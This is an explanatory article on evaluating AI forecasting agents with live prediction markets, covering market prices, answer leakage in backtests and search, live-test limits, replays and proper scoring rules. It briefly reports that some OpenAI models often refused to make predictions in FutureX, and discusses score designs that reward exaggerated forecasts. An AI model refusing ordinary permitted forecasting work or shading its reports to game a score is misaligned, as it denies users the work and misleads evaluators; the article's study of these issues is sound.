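# Live prediction markets as tests of AI agents: leakage, gaming and influence over outcomes

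## What is a live prediction-market evaluation and how is it run?

A live prediction-market evaluation tests how well AI agents forecast real events. The organisers take questions about future events, usually from a prediction market, and either ask each agent for a probability or give it money to bet with. They record every forecast or trade before anyone knows the outcome, then score them after the event. An agent here is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) with tools, typically a web search, sometimes a notebook, and in a few tests a trading account.

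Testing forecasting on a fixed set of old questions would be much quicker, but such sets suffer from contamination, in which test answers reach a model through its training data or tools and its score overstates its ability. The questions and answers are on the web, where developers gather text to train their next models, and a model that has already read who won an election can "forecast" the result perfectly. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, give this as a reason to test models on future events, whose answers nobody has written down yet.

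### Contracts and prices

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Suppose a contract that pays if next month's US inflation figure is above 0.3% trades at $0.60. Someone who expects that outcome can buy this "Yes" contract for 60 cents, while someone who expects the opposite can buy a "No" contract for 40 cents, which pays $1 if the figure is 0.3% or lower. The exchange itself does not bet. Kalshi's *How are prices determined?*, a help page from one of the largest exchanges, explains that the two buyers put up the dollar between them and the winner takes it.

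A price of 60 cents is usually read as a 60% chance because of what traders on each side expect to earn. If the true probability is q, a Yes contract is worth q dollars on average, so buying it at $0.60 brings an average profit of q − 0.60 dollars. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% therefore expects to make 10 cents by buying Yes, and one who thinks it is 50% expects to make 10 cents by buying No. The first trader's orders push the price up and the second's push it down. Only a trader who thinks the chance is exactly 60% expects no profit from either side. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, interprets prices the same way, provided the market is liquid.

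The price need not equal the traders' average belief. The economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 how far apart the two can be, and *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) restates his result. Suppose that traders all have the same budget, care only about expected profit, and spend their whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced. At a price of p, a dollar buys 1/p Yes contracts or 1/(1 − p) No contracts. Every Yes contract needs a matching No contract, and the numbers match only when a share p of the traders buys Yes. So a price of $0.60 means that 60% of traders put the chance above 0.60 and 40% put it below, but it does not show how far above or below. If the Yes buyers put the chance barely above 0.60 and the No buyers are certain that the event will not happen, the average belief is about 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36. If the Yes buyers are certain that it will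 happen and the No buyers put the chance barely below 0.60, the average is about 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. In general, the average can lie anywhere from p² to 2p − p².

That wide range assumes that traders bet their whole budget every time. Bürgi and colleagues also cite models in which the price equals the average belief. In these models, traders stake more cautiously, following a rule economists call logarithmic utility, and their opinions are spread symmetrically around the average.

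For an evaluation, what traders think on average matters less than whether events priced at 60 cents happen about 60% of the time, a property called calibration. Bürgi and colleagues checked this on Kalshi with 313,972 contract prices from 2021 to April 2025. They found that prices were broadly calibrated, as the share of contracts that paid out rose with the price and stayed close to it. The exception was contracts priced below 10 cents, which paid out less often than their prices implied, so people who bought them lost over 60% of their money. Buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. Reading a $0.60 price as a 60% probability is therefore fairly accurate.

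### The order book

In practice, the contract has at least two prices, because traders post offers and wait for someone to accept them. The order book is the list of open offers. A bid is an offer to buy, an ask is an offer to sell, and the spread is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask. If the best bid on the inflation contract is 58 cents and the best ask is 62 cents, anyone who wants to buy Yes immediately pays 62 cents, and anyone who wants to sell it immediately gets 58. A more patient buyer can post a bid at 59 cents, but a seller may never accept it.

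The $0.60 is then the midpoint, and there may be nobody willing to trade at that price. Polymarket, the other large exchange, displays the midpoint as the probability unless the spread is wider than 10 cents, in which case it displays the last trade price.

Bürgi and colleagues reproduce a Kalshi order book from 7 May 2025 for a contract on whether April's inflation figure would exceed 0.3%. The best bid was 28 cents and the best ask was 32 cents. Only 105 contracts, worth $33.60, were on offer at 32 cents, with another $3,336 worth available at 33 cents. A market's liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell without moving the price much, and here a purchase of $33.60 was enough to raise the best ask by a cent. Kalshi's page showed a probability of 28%, the price of the last trade, while the midpoint between the best bid and ask would have given 30%. Either figure is reasonable, so organisers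 comparing an agent with "the market price" have to choose one and fix the moment at which they read it.

### The platforms

Kalshi is a regulated US exchange, licensed in November 2020 by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal agency that oversees derivatives. Customers trade in dollars with no limit on stakes. On Polymarket, an operator matches orders and the trades settle on a blockchain, a public digital ledger. Polymarket's main exchange is offshore and outside the effective reach of US rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets* (2026), though it has also bought a smaller exchange with US approval.

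The Congressional Research Service puts trading over the year to February 2026 at $39.7 billion on Kalshi and $36.2 billion on Polymarket. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, counts $2.7 billion across the two on that year's US midterm elections. Sport accounted for roughly 87% of the money on Kalshi and 38% on Polymarket, so organisers who chose the busiest Kalshi contracts would test agents mainly on sport.

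Two smaller platforms, Manifold and Metaculus, also supply many questions. Manifold is a market where users bet play money. Metaculus is a forecasting platform, not a market. Its users submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy instead of trading contracts with each other.

### One question from start to finish

Organisers first select the contracts, usually by a rule so that they don't favour questions that suit one agent. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a benchmark built on Polymarket, uses about seven contracts per round, chosen from those with the highest trading volume over the previous 24 hours and those attracting sudden interest. Heavy trading makes the price less noisy, and a topical question tests whether an agent can use recent information.

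Next the agent receives information or tools for finding it. Yang and colleagues' benchmark, Prophet Arena, gives every model the same search results and current market prices, so that differences in score come from reasoning and not from searching. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov instead give their reference agent tools to look up the contract's details, its recent prices and the news. In both set-ups the agent can see the market price of 0.60 before it answers.

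The agent then submits its forecast, say 0.80. In most evaluations the organisers log the number with a time stamp, and outsiders have to trust the log. Foresight Arena removes the need for that trust. Before the deadline, the agent publishes a code computed from its forecast and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the forecast from the code, so rival agents cannot copy it. After the deadline, the agent publishes the forecast and the secret number, and a program on the blockchain recomputes the code and checks that it matches the one published earlier, so the agent cannot change its forecast after publishing the code.

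After that comes the wait, which may last a day or the better part of a year depending on the question.

Each question ends with its resolution, the official ruling on the outcome. On Polymarket, each contract has written rules that name a source for the answer, set an end date, and cover awkward cases. After the event, anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and the proposal stands if nobody objects within two hours. An objector must post a bond of the same size, which leads to a second proposal. If that is also disputed, the decision goes to a vote among holders of UMA, a digital token belonging to the outside system that Polymarket uses for rulings. A disputed resolution takes four to six days. Winning contracts then pay $1, and the organisers of the evaluation copy the ruling into their own records, so a wrong vote makes the agent's score wrong as well as the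 payouts.

### Three ways of keeping score

The simplest design scores the agent's probability against the outcome. A common formula is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where Yes is 1, No is 0 and a lower score is better. The forecast of 0.80 scores (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 if inflation exceeds 0.3% and (0.80 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. The current example of this general design is Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), which uses its own formulas. Metaculus runs the major AI models with a fixed prompt on most of its open questions and ranks them as the questions resolve. It also holds tournaments for bots built by outside developers, with professional human forecasters answering some of the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the professionals' lead over the best bots in the latest round was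 not statistically significant.

A score of 0.04 is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the question was, because it is good for an event that looked like a coin toss but poor for one that everybody expected. A second design therefore scores the market price as a forecast too, and subtracts the agent's score from the market's to get the agent's edge over the market. Suppose the agent forecasts 0.80 and the market price is 0.60. If the event happens, the market's Brier score is 0.16 and the agent's edge is 0.16 − 0.04 = +0.12. If it does not happen, the market scores 0.36 and the agent 0.64, an edge of −0.28. An agent that repeats the price has an edge of zero. Foresight Arena works this way, using Polymarket's midpoint at the forecasting deadline. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov have put the system online, but the scores in their April 2026 paper come from a simulation that uses the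 names of real models as placeholders, so they are not evidence of how well any model forecasts.

The third design lets the agent trade. An agent that puts the probability at 0.80 might buy 100 of the inflation contracts at the ask of $0.62, for $62, and finish either $38 up or $62 down, before fees. Its result depends on how much it buys, at what price, and whether it sells before the end. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Six models traded real money on Kalshi and later on Polymarket as well, each agent starting with $10,000, while four newer models traded simulated money for the last three days. Every 15 to 45 minutes, an agent received current prices and spreads, the settlement rules, its holdings, and a summary of its recent wins and losses. It could search the web and write notes for later rounds before deciding whether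 to buy or sell. All the agents chose from the same 29 series of contracts on Kalshi, but they could search the whole exchange on Polymarket. No agent could put more than 15% of its account into any one market.

Polymarket's documentation and Bürgi and colleagues' account of Kalshi both describe order books, where an agent can trade only if another participant has posted an offer. Zhang and colleagues, like Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, trace the incentives on these exchanges to the logarithmic market scoring rule, a formula devised by the economist Robin Hanson under which an automatic dealer always quotes a price. This gives a slightly misleading picture of the conditions a trading agent faces.

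In most evaluations described as prediction-market tests, the agents do not trade. ForecastBench, a continuously updated test from the Forecasting Research Institute, scores the probabilities that models assign to questions. Epoch AI says some of these questions come from Manifold, Polymarket and Metaculus, which it loosely counts as a market. Prophet Arena and Foresight Arena also use existing questions, prices and rulings without placing orders. An agent that trades could affect the market it is tested on. A forecast logged in Foresight Arena does not change the Polymarket price, but an order in Prediction Arena goes to a real exchange and uses up someone's offer. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless judge their agents' positions too small to move prices materially.

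## Does asking about the future keep the answers out of the model?

An agent cannot have memorised the result of an event that has not happened. If developers finish training a model in March, and in April it forecasts who will win an election in May, neither its training data nor any search it runs can contain the result. Organisers can be sure of this without inspecting the training data, as long as they record the forecast before the vote.

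If a question is about the future, an agent cannot have seen a report of the outcome. It may still have seen evidence that has already settled the question in practice, and two agents answering the same question may have had different information. The safeguard is valuable despite these limits because forecasting tests work badly without it.

### How answers leak into backtests

In a backtest, researchers ask an agent about events already settled and try to show it only what was known at an earlier date. They get scores the same day, whereas a live test can take months. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how answers still reach the agent through the choice of questions, through search, and through training data that is more recent than developers state.

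The choice of questions is the least obvious of these. Suppose that in 2021 someone asked "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She died in 2022, so a researcher running a backtest in 2025 can use this as a settled question with the answer no. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could be settled by 2025 only if she had already died. An agent that knows the date of the test can therefore answer correctly without knowing anything about her health.

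Paleka and colleagues use the term "logical leakage" for cases where the fact that a question has already resolved gives away its answer. They found it in at least 3.8% of the questions in a set that Danny Halawi and colleagues had built from questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. For example, "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can only have resolved by 2024 if the answer is yes. In PROPHET, a question set unrelated to Prophet Arena, the share was at least 10%. Researchers can avoid the problem by keeping only questions whose answer they could have confirmed by the time of the test, whichever answer was correct.

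Questions written after the event can reveal their own answers. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) generate questions automatically from daily news. One of them asks whether a body will turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a particular Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would think to ask unless it had happened. Dai and colleagues also generate altered versions with the opposite answer, but Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could use shortcuts in the yes/no questions to get over 80% of them right. They also estimated, subjectively by their own account, that over 90% of the set was too specific for anyone to have asked in advance.

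Search is a worse source of leakage. Google and other search engines let users restrict results to pages from before a given date, but publishers update old pages without changing the date, and a page from 2019 may carry a sidebar from last week. The ranking also leaks later information, even if every page is old, because today's search engine chooses the results. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results gave prominence to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic.

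*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) reports a plainer case of leakage. An agent whose simulated date was 30 January 2026 searched for favourites in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics. The search service Brave, set to return nothing later than that date, returned a fan-wiki page dated 9 January that listed all three medallists from the race on 8 February.

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured how often this happens. They saved the results from several commercial search services while a batch of prediction-market questions was still open. After the outcomes were known, they repeated the same searches for 60 of the questions with each service's date filter switched on. The filtered results practically stated the outcome for 92% of the questions on Exa, 60% on Tavily and 43% on Serper, which returns Google's results. Exa's filter removed every page it had dated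 after the cutoff but let through undated pages, which made up 61% of its results. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.080 when it forecast from Exa's filtered results, and 0.224 when it used results Tavily had returned while the questions were open. A researcher who trusted the filter would have concluded that the model was far better than the market, whose prices scored 0.176 on the full set of 144 questions.

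The remaining route for leakage is training data. Developers publish a training cutoff, the date after which a model's knowledge is meant to stop, to warn users about stale answers rather than to certify a test. OpenAI gave October 2023 for a version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November, a date announced only on 8 November. They concede that it may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a November visit. Using the model's release date is safer, because the weights can't contain anything that happens after release. Later news can still reach the model if the developer adds it to the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.

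### How much a leak is worth

Researchers usually check a backtest by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier ones, they suspect memorisation. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no outcome could be in the training data. Then they split the questions by date, as if the cutoff lay in the middle. Four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, by as much as 0.061 Brier points relative to the human crowd. This gap arose without memorisation, because a model's knowledge is more out of date a year after its cutoff than shortly after it.

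The measured Brier score equals the honest score, which the model would have got from legitimate knowledge alone, minus the reduction due to leakage. A backtest shows only the difference. If a model averages 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff, its honest score could be 0.15 with no leakage, 0.25 with a 0.10 reduction from leakage, or anything up to 1, the worst possible score. Adding more questions gives a more precise estimate of the measured score but doesn't separate the honest score from the effect of leakage.

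A model can benefit from leakage without remembering the answer outright. Zhang and Stadie model leakage as moving the forecast a fraction w of the way from the model's honest probability to the true outcome. This multiplies the error by 1 − w and the Brier score, which is the squared error, by (1 − w)². Suppose the honest forecast is 0.60 and the event happens, for a score of 0.16. A faint memory that pulls the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 0.80, cuts the score by three quarters, to 0.04.

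Researchers tested how much leaked answers improve a model's forecasts by training two copies of an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. Both copies got the same documents, except that one copy's documents also stated the outcomes. With one document per question, the leak improved the Brier score by about 0.01; with 16, by about 0.04; and with 64, by 0.063. On the hardest fifth of the questions, 64 documents improved the score by 0.128.

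Zhang and Stadie looked for leaks in commercial models by checking for a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff, since staleness should set in gradually. They found one in GPT-5.5, whose advantage over two older OpenAI models was 0.078 larger on questions resolving in the 90 days before its December 2025 cutoff than in the 90 days after. This finding is suggestive at best, because only 60 questions fell on one side of the cutoff, and a comparison with other developers' models gave a smaller drop of 0.034 that was not statistically significant. The other models showed no significant drop at their own cutoffs, but the test would probably have missed anything below 0.05 to 0.11.

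A leak too small for Zhang and Stadie to detect could reorder a whole leaderboard. When Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) compared four frontier agents on more than a thousand questions in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, the best and worst scores differed by only 0.033. Zhang and Stadie also needed records from a live test to measure contamination in a backtest, since their evidence on GPT-5.5 came from comparing it with forecasts that ForecastBench had archived before the outcomes were known.

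### What a live test still lets through

A question's answer can become clear months before its official date. Goel and colleagues discarded a question about which country the Pan American Health Organization would review alongside the United States at a meeting on measles on 13 April 2026. The organisation had named Mexico in January. The researchers asked GPT-5.5 to search the web for the earliest date on which anyone could have worked this out, and it gave 11 November 2025. Canada had just lost its measles-free status, and Mexico and the United States were the only other countries nearing the limit for losing theirs. An evaluation that asked agents the question in March 2026 would have been live by any definition, because it would have recorded every forecast before the meeting, but agents could have answered by finding the January press release.

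Tao and colleagues' saved searches suggest that this is not an isolated case. An AI judge flagged 10% of their 60 questions as effectively answered by search results collected while the market was still open. Some flags were mistakes, but in other cases the outcome was already public, such as when a film's review score had passed the threshold in the question.

The problem is worst in the last hours. Polymarket waits two hours for objections before an ordinary resolution, so the result is known for at least that long before the market resolves. An agent that answers in that window is reporting news. Even before the result is known, an agent's score can depend more on when it answers than on how well it forecasts. Suppose one agent gives a football team a 60% chance the day before a match and another gives it 98% with five minutes left and a three-goal lead. If the team wins, the first scores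 0.16 and the second 0.0004, but this difference doesn't show which agent is the better forecaster.

This is why researchers drop forecasts made close to resolution. Tao and colleagues exclude markets that close within 48 hours or are priced below 10% or above 90%, and they stop collecting evidence once the event begins. Goel and colleagues move each question's resolution date back to the earliest day on which the answer could be inferred. Their rule is better in principle, because a 48-hour margin would not have caught the measles question. However, the rule relies on a model to judge when the answer could be inferred.

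Agents asked at different times also have different information, even when nobody knows the answer. Goel and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 three months of news and let it revise its forecasts daily. By the end, its top answer was right on 24.8% of questions, compared with 17.9% when they cut off the news on the first day. If a leaderboard lets one agent answer a month after another, their ranking partly reflects when they answered. Answering later does not always help, though. Over the two weeks that Tao and colleagues tracked, their models' scores stayed roughly flat as events approached, apparently because the search results did not contain the decisive facts.

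A live test with open search scores the search engine along with the model. Tao and colleagues gave Gemini 3.8 Flash evidence from four search services, and its Brier score varied by up to 0.043. When four models read the same evidence, their scores varied by only 0.027. In the cases where models trailed the market badly, missing information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading. For one album's first-week sales, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 units. The market, where at least one trader was watching the sales data, had put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%. The album sold 61,000.

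A company choosing a forecasting system wants a test that rewards quick access to news, because that is part of what it is paying for. But the same advantage is noise to a researcher who wants to know whether models reason better about uncertainty than they did last year. For that purpose, the organisers have to give every agent the same evidence, as Prophet Arena does.

Scoring agents on partial results also introduces a bias. If a test asks a hundred questions of the form "Will this minister resign by December?", the only ones resolved by June are those where the minister has already resigned. An agent that leans towards yes will therefore look better in June than in December. This bias is related to the Queen Elizabeth problem, and organisers can avoid it by counting each question only after its full period has passed.

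Finally, new questions often repeat old ones with a new date. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) found in *HINDCAST* that 2,851 of the 3,427 resolved yes/no markets in their Polymarket sample (83%) ended in No. Without knowing anything about the events, an agent that answered 17% to every question in such a sample would get a Brier score of about 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.14, compared with 0.25 for one that always answered 50%. Some series are even more lopsided. Most of the sample's entertainment markets were about whether a particular song would top the Billboard chart that week, and nearly all of these resolved No.

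Developers can legitimately train for such patterns. *FutureWorld* (2026) is a training environment that rewards agents according to how real events turn out, so each week's results can be used to train them the next week. This leaks no answers, but an agent trained on weekly charts and daily share prices may have learned little about, for example, whether a ceasefire will hold, and its score on a test full of questions about charts and share prices will not show this.

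### FutureX

*FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to run a live test at scale. Most of its questions don't come from prediction markets. According to the first version of the paper (2025), the team began with 2,008 websites, cut them to 636 with the help of language models, and picked 195 by hand, including news sites, government statistics pages, entertainment charts and financial data feeds. For each site they wrote templates such as "What will be the highest point of {stock} on {date}?" A program fills in the blanks to produce about 500 questions a week. The benchmark had a total of 1,272 questions between 20 July and 3 August 2025.

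Every day the system puts that day's questions to 25 models and agents. Eight are plain language models, seven can search the web, and ten are "deep research" agents, which plan and carry out long searches. Each has at most 30 minutes per question, and all start on the same daily schedule because the web would have changed for an agent that ran a day late. Once the resolution date arrives, the system visits the source website up to four times in an afternoon and evening, and a language model extracts the answer. The main comparison excludes OpenAI's o1 and o3 because they often refused to make predictions. The team also lists fake web pages among the things that mislead agents. A live test cannot avoid this hazard because its agents search the real web.

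The paper describes the design as "contamination-impossible", which is true for memorised outcomes. The design's other defences are weaker. The program varies the stock or the rank from day to day so that the same question does not recur, and it uses each template only once per round. But the templates stay fixed, so a developer can still practise on them. Many templates also ask about quantities that barely change. The car that tops a popularity chart today will probably top it tomorrow, so an agent can score well by looking up the current leader.

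Later scoring partly addresses this. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) describes FutureX in March 2026, when it took submissions every Wednesday and had four levels of difficulty. Open-ended questions about volatile quantities counted for 40% of the total, those about stable quantities for 30%, and simple multiple-choice questions for only 10%. The same paper shows how normal it has become to let agents practise before they are scored. In its tests, agents that learn from experience were given the previous week's resolved questions as a warm-up, then frozen before the scored week.

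FutureX discards most of the prediction-market questions it collects. In one week of July 2025, it kept 36 of the 193 that remained after it had removed harmful and subjective ones. It discards them because it considers yes/no questions easy, as a random guesser gets half of them right. That concern is fair when a test counts correct answers, but less so when agents give probabilities, because a guesser who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, which indicates no knowledge of the outcomes.

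### The cost of waiting

Live tests are slow compared with AI development. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes the problem for developers, who must wait days or weeks to learn whether a change to an agent helped. Organisers can either ask only about events that resolve soon, which leaves long-range forecasting mostly untested, or wait longer and publish scores for models that few people still use. Tao and colleagues opened their batch of questions on 14 September 2026 and collected evidence for 14 days. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol after the questions had settled, so the ranking could not include it.

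A live test also cannot be repeated exactly. Liptay and colleagues point out that the web keeps changing, so a second run of the same agent on the same question is a different experiment. If an agent does badly, its developers cannot rerun it under the original conditions to find out whether a better prompt would have helped.

### Replays and consistency checks

Several groups have therefore tried to fix backtests by limiting agents to archived information from the period being tested. FutureSim, by Goel and colleagues, replays the first three months of 2026 one day at a time. It uses 330 questions drawn from Al Jazeera articles and an archive of 7.36 million news articles, captured at the time to exclude later edits. Agents work in a sealed environment without web access, where they can search everything up to the simulated date, revise any forecast, and move on to the next day. The model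 that ranks the search results finished training in mid-2025, so it cannot favour articles because they turned out to matter.

GPT-5.5 did best, with about 25% of its top answers correct. This is a better result than it sounds because the questions offer no list of options. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score for making no forecast, several open-weight models scored below zero in their recommended software but above zero in software that Goel and colleagues wrote for the task. This comparison requires a replay because both versions must be tested on the same three months.

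Hindcast (Ye and colleagues) similarly tested nine open-weight models on 216 resolved Polymarket contracts, letting them read only Reddit posts written before a chosen date, from an archive of about 18 million posts and comments. Reading Reddit improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, with the best falling from 0.234 to 0.179. It helped on sport and awards, where people discuss facts, but hurt on music charts, where the models treated fans' enthusiasm as evidence and dropped their default answer of "no", which was correct.

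The average improvement is probably overstated. Ye and colleagues chose their contracts by having a model search the archive for posts supporting the outcome that had occurred, and they kept only contracts with strong support. This favours events that Reddit users had predicted correctly. Information from the future was kept out of the archive but still affected the choice of questions, much as Paleka and colleagues had warned.

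An agent in a replay such as FutureSim or Hindcast can search only the archive, which may lack useful information. Goel and colleagues think GPT-5.5 lagged the market on Nepal's next prime minister partly because their archive contained no social media. Replays also go out of date as new models are trained on later data. Bench to the Future 2, by Liptay and colleagues, uses 1,417 questions asked in October 2025, with about 10,000 saved web pages for each. By the time it was published in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 already had a training cutoff of January 2026 and appeared to be using knowledge from after the questions were asked. Saving the web pages keeps later information out of the search results but not out of the model's training data, so organisers have to keep collecting new questions, which amounts to running a live test with a delay.

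Tao and colleagues accept this and combine the two. They record search results while questions are open, replay them once the outcomes are known, and rank only models released before the batch began. The drawback is that agents cannot choose their own searches, which is a large part of what a forecasting agent does. Paleka and colleagues would still want a live test, ideally with trading for profit, before accepting any final claim about a forecasting system. It seems right to use replays to find out why an agent fails and live tests to measure how good it is.

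Consistency checks need no outcome, so organisers can run them without waiting. They ask an agent several related questions and see whether the answers obey the laws of probability. The chance that a candidate wins and the chance that she does not must add up to 1, and the chance that she wins the presidency cannot exceed the chance that she wins or inherits it. An agent that gives 0.60 to "she wins" and 0.50 to "she does not" would pay $1.10 for a pair of contracts that together pay $1, losing 10 cents whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues, citing earlier work of their own, say that language models are not very consistent. But consistent forecasts can still be wrong. An agent that gives 0.90 to "she wins" and 0.10 to "she does not" passes the first check whether or not she wins.

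## Which scores reward an agent for reporting what it believes?

The "linear score" rewards an agent for exaggerating, because it awards points equal to the probability the agent gave to whatever happened. A forecast of 0.70 earns 0.70 points if the event happens and 0.30 if it does not. An agent that believes the chance is 70% expects 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.58 points if it reports 0.70, but 0.70 points if it reports 1.00. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that the linear score has intuitive appeal but does not make honest reporting the best strategy.

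A score is proper if an agent gets its best expected score by reporting its true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Developers who train or select language models by their scores will tend to get whatever behaviour scores best, even though a model does not need the points.

### The Brier score

Let q be the agent's belief and p the probability it reports. Its Brier score will be (1 − p)² if the event happens, which it expects with probability q, and p² if the event does not happen. The expected score is therefore

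q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The agent's report has no effect on q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q. Since lower scores are better, the agent gets its best expected score only by reporting what it believes. An agent that believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 0.70, 0.25 if it reports 0.50 and 0.30 if it reports 1.00.

If q is the event's true chance instead of the agent's belief, the same formula gives how much a mistaken belief worsens the agent's average score. An agent that honestly reports 70% when the true chance is 60% scores 0.01 worse on average than one that knows the true chance.

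The proof assumes that the agent wants to maximize its expected score rather than to finish first, that its forecast does not change the event, and that it has no other stake in the outcome. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) describes such stakes as perhaps the biggest pitfall in paying people for their beliefs. For example, a cautious trader who already holds many Yes contracts might shade a paid forecast towards No, so that the forecasting fee offsets some of the loss if the event does not happen.

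### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened. It is never positive, so it is easier to drop the minus sign and treat the score as a penalty, where lower is better. The expected penalty is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and its slope in p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)). The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the penalty is lowest at p = q and this score is strictly proper too.

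The two scores differ most in how they treat confident errors:

| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Log penalty if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 | infinite |

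If an agent raises its forecast from 0.99 to 0.999 and the event doesn't happen, the change adds only 0.02 to its Brier score but 2.3 to its log penalty. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) points out that the log penalty has no upper limit. A single wrong forecast of 0 or 1 therefore makes an agent's average log penalty infinite.

Small errors near 0 and 1 also matter more under the log score than under the Brier score. Suppose an agent reports 0.1% for an event whose true chance is 1%. This raises its expected Brier penalty by about 0.00008, the same as reporting 50.9% for a fair coin toss. Under the log score, the error about the rare event raises the expected penalty by roughly 87 times as much as the error about the coin.

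The better treatment depends on how people will use the forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery restate Mark Schervish's theorem that a proper score for yes/no events is in effect an average over many decisions. In each decision, somebody acts if the probability is above some threshold. For example, a shopkeeper might buy flood insurance if the chance of a flood is above 1%. The Brier score gives every threshold equal weight. The log score weights a threshold c by 1/(c(1 − c)), so a decision with a 1% threshold counts about 25 times as much as one with a 50% threshold. This makes the log score the better choice for rare disasters, if organisers can trust the rulings on whether they happened.

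### Accuracy

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the agent's forecast was on the correct side of 50%. It in effect puts all its weight on that threshold, so it cannot distinguish between forecasts on the same side. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event with a true chance of 0.6, for which Alice reports 0.6 and Bob reports 1.0. Both count as predicting yes and are right 60% of the time, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 and Bob's is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40.

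Accuracy is a proper score, as Gneiting and Raftery note, because an honest report never does worse on average than a dishonest one. But it is not strictly proper, so it gives Bob no reason to admit any doubt.

Organisers can lose the same information by asking for a yes or no instead of a probability. Yang and colleagues compared ways of getting a probability out of a model on 100 events. When they asked GPT-5 for a probability directly, its Brier score was 0.165, and rewording the request changed this by at most 0.006. When they asked it ten times for a yes or no and used the share of yes answers as the probability, its score was 0.239, hardly better than answering 50% every time. This is probably because a model that thinks an event is 70% likely will answer yes almost every time, so the share of yes answers is close to 1 instead of 0.7.

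### Why good calibration is not enough

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split an average Brier score into three parts. To do this, group the forecasts by the probability stated, and compare how often the events in each group happened with the stated probability and with the overall rate. Then

Brier score = uncertainty + reliability error − discrimination.

Uncertainty is ō(1 − ō), where ō is the share of all the events that happened. It depends only on the questions. Reliability error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, and it is zero for a perfectly calibrated agent. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and ō, so it measures how well the agent separates likely events from unlikely ones. (Murphy called this last part "resolution", but it has nothing to do with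 the ruling on a question.)

Suppose an agent forecasts 100 events. It gives 50 of them an 80% chance, and 35 of those happen. It gives the other 50 a 20% chance, and 5 of those happen. Overall 40% of the events happen, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Each group's observed frequency is 10 percentage points from its forecast, so the reliability error is 0.1² = 0.01. Each is also 30 points from the overall rate, so discrimination is 0.3² = 0.09. The Brier score is 0.24 + 0.01 − 0.09 = 0.16. If an agent's forecasts are all different, organisers have to group similar ones, and the formula is then only approximate.

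An agent can be perfectly calibrated without any discrimination, meaning that its forecasts don't separate likely outcomes from unlikely ones. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal election with 100 cardinals and a question about each one's chances. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Exactly one of the 100 becomes pope, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has given no information about which cardinal will win. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster looks miscalibrated, because 20% of the favourites win and none of the others do. The 10% forecasts could never look calibrated after a single election, because the share of favourites who win must be either 0% or 20%.

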